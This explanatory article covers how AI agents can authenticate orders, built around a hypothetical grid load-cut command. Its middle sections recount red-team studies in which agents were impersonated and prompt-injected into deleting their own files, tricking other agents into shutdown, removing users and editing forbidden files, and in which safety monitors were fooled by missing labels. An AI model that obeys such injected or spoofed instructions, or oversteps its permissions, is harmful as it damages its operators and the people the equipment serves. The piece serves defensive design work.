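# How an AI agent can verify that an order comes from a legitimate authority

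## What must be proved before an agent obeys an order

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software, and it can change settings that have effects outside the computer. Agents take instructions from people and, increasingly, from other agents. Here, an order is any message, from any sender, that tells an agent to do or stop something. Verifying an order means establishing, before the agent acts, that it came from someone with the authority to give it. A control-room engineer who gets a strange phone call may recognize the caller's voice or can call back, but an agent mostly receives text, which anyone can write.

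The basic ideas come from computer security. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) described a guard program that decides which requests can reach a file or machine. The guard must establish who made the request (authentication) and whether the rules allow that party to make it (authorisation). They called the source of a request a principal; here the term covers any person, office, organisation or program in whose name someone makes a request or gives an order. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on systems of language-model agents, draws on their vocabulary to define a principal's authority as the operations and binding decisions open to it, the resources they apply to, and any approvals they need.

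### The load-cut order

In an invented example, an agent manages a data centre. It schedules computing jobs and can switch the site from the public grid to its own generators. On a cold evening, it receives a message from the regional grid operator's agent. According to the message, the national energy regulator has ordered the site to cut the power it draws by 40 megawatts within ten minutes (the "load-cut order").

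Governments do issue similar orders, though to companies rather than software. On 26 January 2026, during a winter storm, the US Energy Secretary signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*. It let PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and the District of Columbia, direct data centres and other large customers to start their backup generators. A later version, the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), also let PJM call on transmission owners and local distribution companies to carry it out, so an instruction might pass through several organisations before reaching a site. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* counts 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026 in which the department used this emergency power, 23 of them caused by weather. Combs (2026), in *Emergency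 order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reported that another order followed within two weeks.

An agent can do harm by obeying a false order to cut load as well as by ignoring a true one, so it should not simply comply when in doubt. A needless cut wastes computing time and can also endanger the grid. In May 2026 the body that oversees the reliability of North American grids issued its highest level of alert about data centres. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, it had found that the risk of outages rises when such large users switch on or off unexpectedly. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes data centres dropping 3 gigawatts from PJM's grid within seconds that year. A forged load-cut order that fooled seventy-five sites would remove the same amount.

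### Five questions

Before obeying an order, an agent must establish which key signed it, that it has not been altered, that it is still current, that the sender is authorized to give it, and that the body behind it is legitimate. The agent must check each of these separately, because an order can pass some checks and fail others.

The order must first be tied to a key, a secret that only the regulator holds. A stranger could type out the load-cut order with the regulator's letterhead and a plausible order number, but it would fail this test because nothing ties the text to that secret. Some control systems in use do not check for this. Positive Security's *BlinkenCity* (2025) reported that several European countries steer part of their renewable power by radio commands with no authentication, though the company that runs the system denies that this is dangerous.

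Suppose the regulator does sign an order to cut 4 megawatts, but someone changes the figure to 40 before the order reaches the agent. The signature is genuine and came from the right key, but the text is no longer what the regulator signed.

Suppose instead that nobody alters the text, but someone resends January's order, with its original signature, on a mild day in April when the grid has power to spare. Security engineers call this a replay: sending a genuine old order again so that the recipient obeys it a second time. The load-cut order is especially easy to replay because "within ten minutes" fits any day of the year unless the order also carries a date. The agent therefore needs proof that an order is still in force, and an order that the regulator has since cancelled fails this test too.

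An order can be fresh, intact and signed by the regulator, and still be one that the regulator has no power to give. For example, the data centre might run the computers of an emergency call centre, and the law might exempt such sites. The real order of January 2026 exempted hospitals, 911 call centres and water treatment works, among others. PJM could also use it only late in a shortage, just before or during the level of emergency at which operators cut off ordinary customers. Authority is therefore the power under the applicable rules to give this order to this recipient now. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) states formally that neither proof of an agent's identity nor proof that someone delegated powers to it entails that a particular request from it is authorised. Whether a request is authorised can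 change with the resource, the circumstances and the time.

The last failure is the hardest to see from inside a data centre. Overnight, the government dismisses the regulator's board by a decree that a court then suspends. The replacements stay in the building and have the signing key. During a real shortage, they order a 40-megawatt cut at a site that the statute covers. The key, text and date are all correct, and the statute gives the office the power to order the cut. But the order is legitimate only if the body giving it rightfully holds its power and is using it lawfully, and here that is in doubt.

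### Hashes, keys and signatures

The questions about the key and the text have an exact technical answer, which begins with the hash. A hash is a short number of fixed length that a computer calculates from a text of any length. Changing "4 megawatts" to "40 megawatts" in an order produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a given hash to a text that produces it. But you can't tell from a hash alone where an order came from, because anyone who alters the order can calculate a new hash for it.

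To prove where an order came from, the regulator needs a pair of keys, which are two mathematically related numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Calculating the private key from the public one would take far more computing power than any attacker has. To sign the order, the regulator's software hashes the text and combines the hash with the private key to produce a digital signature. The data centre then checks the signature using the text it received and the regulator's public key. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that text. Because it tests for both origin and alteration, a failure does not show which of the two went wrong. A successful check shows that somebody used the regulator's private key, but that could be the regulator or a thief.

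An older technique uses a single secret that both sides hold. The sender calculates an authentication code from the secret and the text, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares. Shared-secret methods are fast. In 1992, Lampson and colleagues put shared-key encryption at 1,000 to 5,000 times the speed of public-key encryption. These methods work well between two parties who trust each other, but they suit the load-cut order badly because it involves three parties. If only the regulator and the grid operator know the secret, the data centre cannot check the code. If the data centre knows it too, it can check the code but cannot rule out that the grid operator wrote the order itself. The data centre also could not prove the order's source to a court or an insurer afterwards, since it could have produced the code itself. A digital signature can still be checked after the order is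 passed along, so the data centre and the court have the same assurance of its source that the grid operator had.

Many agents today carry an API key or bearer token, which is weaker than either. It is a string that software presents to gain access, much like a password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency NIST, points out that such strings do not prove identity, because anyone who obtains one can use it.

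### From a key to a regulator

A public key does not identify its owner, so the data centre needs evidence that this one belongs to the regulator. That evidence is usually a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given principal. To check the certificate, the data centre needs the signer's public key, and evidence that this key is also genuine. The chain ends at a root of trust, a key or register that the data centre accepts without further proof, typically because the data centre's operator installed it beforehand.

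Lampson and colleagues found a compact way to write such reasoning down. One principal speaks for another if, whenever the first says something, one may believe that the second says it too. They write this as A ⇒ B. "Says" is a technical word here and applies to keys as well as to people. A key says whatever its signature covers. People never reach a computer directly, only through some key, wire or terminal that speaks for them. Suppose that a public registry certifies the keys of government bodies. The load-cut order then rests on four statements:

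1. RootKey ⇒ Registry. The site's operator installed this key and takes it on trust.
2. Registry ⇒ Regulator. The site's operator has decided to believe the registry about which keys are the regulator's.
3. RootKey says (RegulatorKey ⇒ Regulator). This is the certificate.
4. RegulatorKey says "cut 40 megawatts within ten minutes". This is the signed order.

The relation is transitive. The root key speaks for the registry and the registry speaks for the regulator, so the root key speaks for the regulator. Lampson and colleagues then apply the handoff rule, which lets anyone who already speaks for a principal appoint another to speak for it. The certificate is such an appointment, so the regulator's key speaks for the regulator. Since the order is signed with that key, it follows that the regulator says "cut 40 megawatts within ten minutes".

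The statement that requires the most trust is Registry ⇒ Regulator. It is unavoidable, although Lampson and colleagues concede that it looks too strong. Whoever controls the registry's private key can make a new key pair, certify it as the regulator's, and sign any number of load-cut orders.

In the example, the order reaches the data centre through the grid operator's agent. If that agent signs its own message reporting what the regulator wants, the data centre has only "GridKey says Regulator says cut 40 megawatts". Lampson and colleagues call this quoting, and warn that the quoted party may never have said it, since the one quoting "could be mistaken or lying". An encrypted line between the two agents does not help. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim. Unless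 each checks whom the other represents, an impostor can pose as the hospital and submit false claims. A quoted order is still useful as information. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates facts that may influence an agent's decision from sources that may grant it permission. The data centre's agent might reasonably ask the regulator for confirmation because of the quotation, but it does not yet have an order to obey.

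There are two ways to show that a quoted order carries the regulator's authority. The grid operator's agent can attach the original order with the regulator's signature, in which case the agent's honesty hardly matters. Or the regulator can sign a statement that the grid operator speaks for it. Without limits, such a statement would be reckless, because everything the grid operator said, on any subject, would count as the regulator's word. Lampson and colleagues mention a narrower form that holds only for certain statements, and in practice a delegation credential would limit the grid operator to, say, load cuts in one region for one week. The January order worked in the second way, with the Secretary giving PJM a power to direct data centres, subject to conditions and an expiry date, instead of writing to each one.

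### What the mathematics leaves open

Cryptography establishes which key signed an order and whether the text has changed, provided that the private key has stayed private and the root of trust is the right one. It only partly establishes whether the order is current. A signature can protect a date inside the order, but the data centre also needs a reliable clock, a list of the orders it has already carried out, and a way to learn of cancellations. Lampson and colleagues left timeliness out of their theory, but their working system used timestamps, and they noted that a channel carrying commands must also ensure that each command arrives at most once.

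Authority rests on records and law. To give commands a truth value, Lampson and colleagues read "read file foo" as "it would be a good thing to read file foo". On that reading, the four statements prove only that, according to the regulator, a cut of 40 megawatts would be a good thing. To conclude that the site must make the cut, the agent needs a separate rule, which someone has to write from the statutes. That rule can be fiddly to write. For example, the section of the Federal Power Act behind the January order gives the emergency power to "the Commission". The Secretary of Energy holds it only because another statute transferred it, as the Department of Energy explains in a footnote. A program that included only the first statute would reject a lawful order.

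Legitimacy also depends on law, and sometimes on questions that courts have not yet decided. Lampson and colleagues note that speaking for the US Congress takes a majority of both houses under defined procedures, but they set such cases aside. Software can count signatures from a majority of members, but it cannot determine from those signatures whether the members hold their seats lawfully.

The first practical step is to set up a verifier, which is ordinary program code that tests signatures and limits before an action can take effect. It has to run outside the language model. The next steps are to define the exact form of the signed order and to keep the keys safe. It then makes sense to trace which agent is acting for whom and to tie a key to a public office. Only after that can a dispute over who rightfully holds the office be separated from technical faults. The steps after that are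 to arrange how authority is withdrawn, including from work already under way, and to decide what the agent should do when it has only ten minutes and the checks would take longer. Testing and auditing come last because they require the whole arrangement to be in place.

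## Why the check must run outside the language model

Instructing the data centre's agent to make sure that an order is genuine before obeying it is the simplest design, but a weak one. The software around the language model joins its standing instructions, incoming messages, opened files and tool results into one long text, called the context, and the model continues that text. A command from the owner and a sentence that merely looks like one therefore reach the model in the same form, so anyone who can get words into the context can try to steer the agent. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) distinguishes a direct form, in which the attacker writes to the model, from an indirect form, in which the model meets the attacker's words in a web page or email. A forged load-cut order could arrive as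 a message or as a line hidden in a weather bulletin that the agent looks up.

### A live test with six agents

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited twenty AI researchers to try to break six live agents over two weeks in February 2026. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, had an email account and could run shell commands, which go straight to the operating system. The agents talked to their owners, other people and each other on the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Their software, OpenClaw, keeps an agent's instructions and memory in files that the agent can rewrite.

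The study is a set of cases meant to find out whether certain failures could happen at all, so the researchers did not estimate how often they happen or record every failed attack. They also disregarded OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of the agents' chat channels. A careful company would not run its agents like this, although an agent that takes orders from a grid operator can't shut out outsiders altogether.

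In one case, a researcher who had already made suspicious requests in a channel changed their display name there to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the name changes, was not the owner's, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange and relied on the display name and the tone of the messages. It accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files on command, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded this way. An ordinary program that compared the user ID with the owner's would have rejected the impostor in both channels.

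Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory file, and a check that day would have found a harmless document. But the document stayed on a website where the researcher could keep editing it. The researcher then added invented holidays, each with its own rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", for example, Ash was supposed to trick other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the text after each refusal, and eventually Ash complied in every case. It also removed people from the server because the researcher had added them to a table of banned members, and it shared the link with other agents without being prompted.

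The agents also resisted some attacks. One researcher pasted in fake tags and configuration lines that imitated system commands for switching off safety rules. The agent resisted more than 14 variations, replying that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". But the requests were suspect even without the tags, and Shapira and colleagues think the agent was responding to their content rather than to their format or claimed authority. Judging requests by their content would be little help with a forged load-cut order, because a real regulator might well ask for the same thing.

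Two agents, Doug and Mira, correctly rejected a false claim of ownership, but they relied on evidence that an impostor could have faked. A researcher had emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and alleging that an impostor had stolen Andy's email and Discord accounts. The agents asked on Discord and took the reply from Andy's account, "I am still me, your creator", as proof. A thief in control of the account would have written the same. The agents also treated their agreement with each other as confirmation, although both were relying on that one account. When the researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph, Doug replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." This reasoning is sound, but it would leave an owner who really had lost the account with no way to regain control. Better judgement would not have solved the problem, since the agents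 had nothing independent to check against.

### How newer models respond to claimed authority

Newer models are harder to fool with a bare claim. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash programming tasks where passing every test required editing a file they were not allowed to touch. In 52 runs, a message falsely claimed that someone in charge had authorized the edit. Sol made the edit in two of these runs and Gemini in one, though Gemini undid it a turn later. In another 104 runs, a message reported that a fellow agent had already edited the file, and no model edited it. Both of Sol's edits came in the seven runs where it had a shell and a text editor. It made none in the seven runs where it had the same strict instructions but could change files only by writing a formal patch. These numbers are too small to give a reliable failure rate,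 but an attacker who can keep sending messages needs only one to work.

Some models reject an unsupported claim of identity but accept it after a test they devised themselves. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user was one of their developers, and none accepted the claim. When asked to write questions that would tell a developer from an ordinary user, Claude declined, and ChatGPT wrote questions but concluded that the answers could not establish identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama graded the answers, which drew on public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and accepted the user as a developer. Qwen and Mistral added that this brought no new privileges, so the mistake had no consequences in the experiment. It could have consequences at a data centre, where a retired grid engineer with no authority to give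 orders could pass an agent's quiz on grid procedure.

Agents have also trusted one another too much. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested carried out a malicious command when another agent asked it to. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examined 1,488 chains of interaction and found that risk increased with the trust between agents. The newer models did better when Zhang put them in teams of three with a shared message board. They typically rechecked a teammate's claim before acting on it, but they were all working on the same code and could each inspect it. The data centre's agent has no shared code to inspect when the grid operator's agent reports what the regulator wants.

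Model developers have written rules for these situations. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which every instruction has a level of authority, and the model should prioritize the higher level when instructions conflict. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the levels in a revised version, from highest to lowest, as platform (OpenAI's own rules), developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. The first version, quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, already treated quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, and any instructions inside them only as information.

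*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, has a similar rule for documents, search results and the output of subordinate agents. Claude need not follow instructions from other AI agents unless they are its principals. It should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic, and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. Yet Anthropic also wants Claude to comply with its genuine requests to pause, which requires some way to verify that a request came from Anthropic.

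Under either set of rules, the data centre's agent should treat the grid operator's message as information unless the data centre has authorised that sender to instruct the agent. This is a sensible default, and it probably explains some of the refusals in the experiments. But the rules only cover how a model should treat an unverified claim and provide no way to verify it. Anthropic also concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

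### Signatures and labels inside the text

Suppose the load-cut order arrives with the regulator's digital signature, and the model reads both. To check the signature, the model would have to hash the order and then do arithmetic on numbers typically at least 77 digits long, without a mistake. An ordinary program does this in well under a millisecond. A language model predicts likely text, and "the signature is valid" is likely to follow a signature whether or not it is true. A strong model could write a program to do the calculation, but then the program would be doing the checking, and the model would still have to run it and act on the result.

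In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tampered with proofs of authorization in ten ways and asked four models to decide whether to request a protected action, such as a payment. Of the ten, only resending an old proof greatly reduced requests in at least three models. Requests fell by 73 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 for Nemotron 3 Super, but by only 3 for Llama 4 Maverick. The models may have recognized old proofs by their dates. Zhu and colleagues note that a model can use visible dates, signers' names and limits, but cannot see a cryptographic defect that only the checking tool can detect.

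Anyone who can write to an agent can type "VERIFIED" above an order, so the model can't tell from that label whether a separate program has checked the signature. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested such labels on language models acting as safety monitors. Each model had to approve or refuse 40 risky actions, with a note that the action was authorized. Qwen2.5-14B approved 9% of the actions when the note was marked "(UNVERIFIED)", 98% when it had no mark, and 98% when it began with "VERIFIED". For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 5%, 60% and 61%. An attacker would hardly need to forge the label, since leaving it out worked about as well.

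Labels also get lost when nobody is attacking. Hu had five models shorten such notes for an agent's memory, and they dropped the label from between 36% and 90% of the notes, depending on the model. When the notes passed through a summarizer and then a memory step, approval of risky actions rose from 5% or less to between 57% and 81%. Most of the models in the study were small, but the approval rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger hosted model, also rose from 6% to over 98% when the label was missing. Telling the monitors to reject unverified authorizations worked for some models, but others remained vulnerable or began to refuse legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data. In practice, that means a field that ordinary code writes and reads, and that no model can rephrase.

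Other researchers have tried to create marks that an attacker can't forge. *Signed-Prompt* (2024) replaces sensitive commands with secret words, so that the model deletes something on reading "toeowx" but not on reading "delete". The method scored 100% in the paper's own tests. But a secret word is only a password, and it no longer protects the command once the model repeats it where an attacker can see it. *FATH* (2024) calculates tags with a keyed hash and places them around the user's instructions. The model must then label each part of its answer as a response to authorized or unauthorized instructions, and a program keeps only the authorized part. The program is reliable, but it depends on the model to label each part correctly.

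*Prompt Fencing* (2025) puts digital signatures on the separate parts of a prompt. In *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026), Rajagopalan and Rao combine authenticated prompts with a chain of hashes that reveals any later tampering with the context. They report that their system, which also limits actions by policy, detected every attack in tests covering six categories, with no false alarms. However, an attacker who knows the design may find an attack outside those categories. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, a security company.

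A program can rely on signatures like these, but their effect on a model is much less predictable. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims that came with a verified source. When the claims were false, Llama 4 Maverick chose the protected action 98% of the time in both conditions, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Nemotron's rate fell from 50% to zero when the source was verified, but meaningless data in the same format raised it to 83%. Shapira and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of systems that process instructions and data together, and argue that it persists even with an authentication layer.

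### Where to put the verifier

The verifier should therefore be ordinary code, but it matters where this code runs. It could be a tool that the model can choose to call, a filter on incoming messages, or a gate that every action must pass.

The check is easiest to add as a tool. The agent receives the load-cut order, calls the tool, and learns whether the regulator's signature is valid. But the model decides whether to call it. Injected text could persuade the model that someone has already checked the order, or that there is no time to check it. The model could also check one order and carry out another, or go ahead after the tool has reported a failure. Doug and Mira were free to choose how to check, and they used the account in doubt. A tool is still useful for catching a defective order early, so the agent can ask for a proper one.

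A filter runs on every message before the model sees it, so the model can't skip it. A filter that compared user IDs would have stopped the false "Chris" in both channels. However, it covers only the channels where someone has installed it, and Ash's constitution came in through a linked document. It also has to distinguish orders from other messages. A forged order worded as news ("the regulator has told all sites to cut 40 megawatts") might get through as harmless information. The filter finishes before the agent starts, so it can't affect what the agent does with a genuine order or detect whether the regulator cancels that order after the check.

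A gate sits between the agent and the equipment. To switch the site to its generators, the agent must submit the signed order with its request. The gate checks the signature and compares the order with the exact action requested. This is the guard that Lampson and colleagues described, with a language model making the requests. Zhu and colleagues tested such a gate with invalid proofs. Nemotron and Llama requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none, and the gate let none of these requests through. Its code rejects every invalid proof by design, which is the reason for using code. The site's safety therefore does not depend on which model its operator bought. After 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model up-to-date facts, and each time it chose a safe alternative.

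The gate matters even when the order is genuine. Suppose the regulator has ordered the 40-megawatt cut, and the agent opens the site's maintenance notes to see how to carry it out. Someone has added an instruction to the notes to also switch off the cooling pumps during any load cut. The signature covers the order but not the notes, yet the model reads both in the same context and may treat the added instruction as part of the job. A tool would correctly report that the order is valid, and a message filter would have been right to let it in. Only the gate would block the command to switch off the pumps, because the order doesn't cover them.

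Injected text can also misdirect the agent within an order's limits. If the added line instead told the agent to stop a particular customer's computing jobs first, the cut would still be 40 megawatts and the gate would allow it. To prevent this, the data centre's operator would have to write another rule about whose jobs the agent may stop. The more freedom an order leaves the agent, the more an attacker can do without breaking the order's terms.

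The gate also fails if the agent can bypass it. Every protected action must pass a check, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. An agent with unrestricted shell access, like those in *Agents of Chaos*, might reach the generator software directly. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that check at a lower level, for example by intercepting a browser's web requests or confining the processes in which tools run. These systems can catch actions that a check on the agent's tool calls would miss. They also describe a design in which a separate program holds the credentials and carries out the approved operation itself. With this design at the data centre, only the gate would have the password to the switching equipment, so an agent that found another route still could not log in.

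A gate cannot detect that a properly signed claim is false. When Zhu and colleagues simulated enough compromised signers to satisfy the rules, Llama requested the action and the gate allowed it in every false case. A gate also cannot make an agent act. If injected text convinces the agent that a genuine load-cut order is a hoax, no request reaches the gate, and the site keeps drawing power during a shortage. This is a good reason to add a filter, which can record each valid order as it arrives and alert the control room if no matching action has reached the gate before the deadline. Both programs need an order whose terms code can compare with an action, so a signed paragraph of English is not enough.

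## Signing an order so that it cannot be altered, redirected or reused

A digital signature protects only the text it covers. If the regulator signs just "cut 40 megawatts within ten minutes", anyone with a copy of the order can send it again later. They can also send it to a different site, because the order doesn't name one. The regulator should put everything the gate has to check into named fields and sign them all together. The load-cut order needs at least nine fields, each of which blocks an attack.

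| Field | In the load-cut order | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The national energy regulator | Pass off an order from another office that shares the key |
| Recipient | This data centre | Send one site's order to many others |
| Action | Reduce power drawn from the grid | Use the signature for a different command |
| Limits | 40 megawatts, until 22:00 | Make the cut larger or longer |
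| Legal basis | The emergency power and its version | Have the site apply a power with fewer conditions |
| Issue time | 14 January, 18:00 | Deliver an old order after a newer one, as if it replaced it |
| Expiry | 14 January, 18:10 | Hold the order back until a mild day in April |
| Unique number | A long random number | Deliver the order twice within the ten minutes |
| Key identifier | The regulator's key for load cuts | Use a signature from a key meant for other business |

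The recipient has to be a field in the order itself, because the signature would not cover a site name given only in the accompanying email.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández use a similar list for an agent's request for permission, which includes the agent, the action, the resource, the circumstances, the version of the rules, a single-use number and a time. Without the agent's identity, one agent could use a permission that another had obtained. To identify the rules, they hash the text together with its version number, so nobody can substitute an older, laxer text unnoticed. They also add a label for the message's purpose. The regulator's orders need such a label too, because its staff will sign practice orders during drills, and someone could send one to a site as a real order.

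### One order, one string of bytes

Software can write the same order in many ways. In JSON, a text format common in web software, `{"mw":40}` and `{"mw": 40.0}` mean the same thing but have different hashes. A genuine order will fail the signature check if the grid operator's software changes the spacing before forwarding it.

A string of bytes with two meanings is more dangerous. If the software joins the fields without separators, a cut of 4 megawatts with priority 01 and a cut of 40 megawatts with priority 1 both become "401", so a signature on either is valid for the other. A JSON order with two "mw" entries, 4 and 40, causes similar trouble if the program that checks limits reads the first entry and the program that controls the switches reads the last.

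The regulator and the sites therefore need one fixed encoding. The internet standard RFC 8785 provides one for JSON by sorting the field names, removing optional spaces and allowing only one way to write each number. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a payment-authorization design from the company ChainIT, adds that the parties must agree on how to write dates, accented characters and empty fields.

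A receiver that checks a message on arrival can hash the exact bytes it received. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping agents, uses this method for ordinary requests. For signed authorizations to buy, it requires the fixed encoding defined in RFC 8785, partly because businesses store these authorizations as evidence of the customer's consent. The load-cut order also needs a fixed encoding, because it passes through the grid operator's agent and might come before a court months later.

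### Approving one text and signing another

The person who approves an order might not see what the system signs. Suppose an agent at the regulator shows the duty officer a summary listing a cut of 4 megawatts, but sends the signing program a file listing a cut of 40. The officer approves, the program signs the file, and every later check succeeds. Blackburn and colleagues describe the same fault in companies where two employees approve a payment on a screen that does not match the file the company transmits.

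They propose tying the approval to the hash of the exact transaction. The program that sends the payment recalculates the hash from the payment instruction and compares it with the approved one. But the duty officer can't tell from a hash what the transaction is, and so still depends on the program that draws the screen. That program should build the display from the bytes that the key will sign, and run on a device that the drafting agent cannot alter.

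When an agent approves an order, the model reads a draft in its context and then asks a tool to sign a file, which another program may have changed in the meantime. The tool should sign only if the file's hash matches that of the draft the model read.

### What the verifier checks

When the data centre's agent submits the load-cut order with a command for the switches, the gate goes through these steps. It stops at the first failure and logs the reason, so staff can tell whether the cause was a slow clock or a forgery.

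1. Read the order. Every field must appear exactly once, in the fixed encoding, with nothing extra. Otherwise refuse: *malformed*.
2. Look up the key identifier among the keys that the site trusts for live load-cut orders from this issuer. Otherwise refuse: *unknown key or wrong issuer*.
3. Check the signature on the exact bytes received, using the algorithm on file for that key. Otherwise refuse: *invalid signature*.
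4. Compare the recipient with the site's own identity. Otherwise refuse: *wrong recipient*.
5. Compare the issue time and expiry with the site's clock, and the order's lifetime with the longest the site allows. Otherwise refuse: *not yet valid, expired or valid for too long*.
6. Find out whether the regulator has withdrawn the key or the order. If so, or if the gate cannot tell, refuse: *withdrawn or status unknown*.
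7. Test the action and limits against the site's rules for that legal basis. Otherwise refuse: *outside authority*.
8. Compare the order with the exact command from the agent. Otherwise refuse: *command does not match*.
9. Look for the issuer and unique number in the record of used numbers. If they are there, refuse: *already used*. If not, add them in the same indivisible operation.
10. Send the command to the switches and log the result.

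In step 3, the algorithm has to come from the site's own files, or an attacker could name a weak one in the message. The gate checks the unique number last so that a refused order does not use it up. If the gate recorded numbers before checking signatures, an attacker who had seen a genuine order could block it by sending a worthless message with the same number first. The record should hold the order's number rather than its signature, because two different signatures can be valid for the same order.

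The gate must keep a used number for as long as it would still accept the order. If the site allows for a difference of 30 seconds between its clock and the regulator's, the gate will accept an order that expires at 18:10:00 until the site's clock reads 18:10:30. After that, it can delete the number, because step 5 will stop any copy. If no order may last longer than L and the clock allowance is d, the gate needs to keep a number for at most L + 2d, which here is eleven minutes. Without an expiry, it would have to keep the number for ever.

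This works only if the clock never goes backwards. If someone set it back the next day to 18:05 on the day of the order, they could reuse the order, because the gate would have deleted its number. The gate should store the latest time its clock has shown and stop accepting orders if the clock shows an earlier one. If it loses its record in a crash, it can refuse every order issued before the restart and ask for a new one. A site with two gates needs a single shared record, or each gate could accept the same order once. Blackburn and colleagues point out a similar gap in spending limits, where two simultaneous requests can both pass because each is checked against the same balance.

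The power could also fail after the gate has recorded the number but before anyone knows whether the switches have moved. Repeating the command without checking might cut 80 megawatts instead of 40. Blackburn and colleagues treat a payment that times out as having an unknown outcome, which the software must look up before trying again. The gate could likewise read the site's power meter before repeating the command. The regulator can reduce the risk by ordering a ceiling, such as "draw no more than 60 megawatts until 22:00", because obeying a ceiling twice has the same effect as obeying it once.

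### Payment mandates as a working case

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies similar ideas to shopping. A customer signs mandates to authorize an agent's purchase. These are credentials that set limits on the purchase. AP2 has two types of mandate, each with two stages. The Checkout Mandate covers the items and the terms of sale, and the Payment Mandate authorizes the payment.

Suppose a customer wants running shoes for at most $120. The shopping agent drafts open mandates with these limits, and a separate component called the Trusted Surface gets the customer's signature. According to Eco's explainer on the protocol, the open mandates must contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. A thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's private key. When the agent finds a pair for $110, it signs closed mandates for that exact purchase. The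 store and the payment processor then check the closed mandates against every limit the customer set.

Under UCP, the Checkout Mandate must also include the store's signature on the terms, so the buyer's side signs that signature along with everything else. Neither side can then change the price without detection. AP2 also requires all such checks to run in deterministic code, even when an agent is responsible for them.

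The regulator could use the same two stages by signing a range of permitted cuts and letting the grid operator sign the exact cut for each site. But an agent can still choose badly within the limits of a mandate or a load-cut order. If fake reviews persuade it to buy worthless shoes for $119, the closed mandates will still be valid.

### Choosing a signature algorithm

The verifier's steps are the same for any signature algorithm. Ed25519, which uses elliptic curves, is fast and compact but would not withstand a large quantum computer. In August 2024, NIST published two signature standards meant to withstand one. ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. The standards give these sizes, in bytes:

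| Algorithm | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 |

The standards don't specify speeds, but in optimised software on an ordinary processor, Ed25519 and ML-DSA both sign and check an order in well under a millisecond. ML-DSA takes several times as long as Ed25519 to sign, but about the same time to check. SLH-DSA-128s can take a few tenths of a second to sign, which is fast enough for an order that the regulator issues a few times a year.

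A signature's size hardly matters over the internet but can matter a lot on slow links. A radio control channel running at 200 bits per second would take under 3 seconds to send an Ed25519 signature but over two minutes to send an ML-DSA-65 one, which is more than a fifth of the ten minutes that the load-cut order allows. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends ML-DSA-65 for most uses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Agency Publishes Post-Quantum Guidance For Firms*.

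A shared-secret code is enough between the gate and the switches, because the data centre's operator owns both ends and has no outsider to convince. These messages still need unique numbers and expiry times. Quantum computers are much less of a threat to such codes. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST believes its approved shared-key methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its post-quantum levels.

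### How a quantum computer could forge an order

Ed25519 relies on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. It starts from a public point B on a curve. The private key gives a secret number a, and the public key A is B added to itself a times, or A = aB. Finding a from A and B would take an ordinary computer around 2¹²⁶ steps with the best publicly known method.

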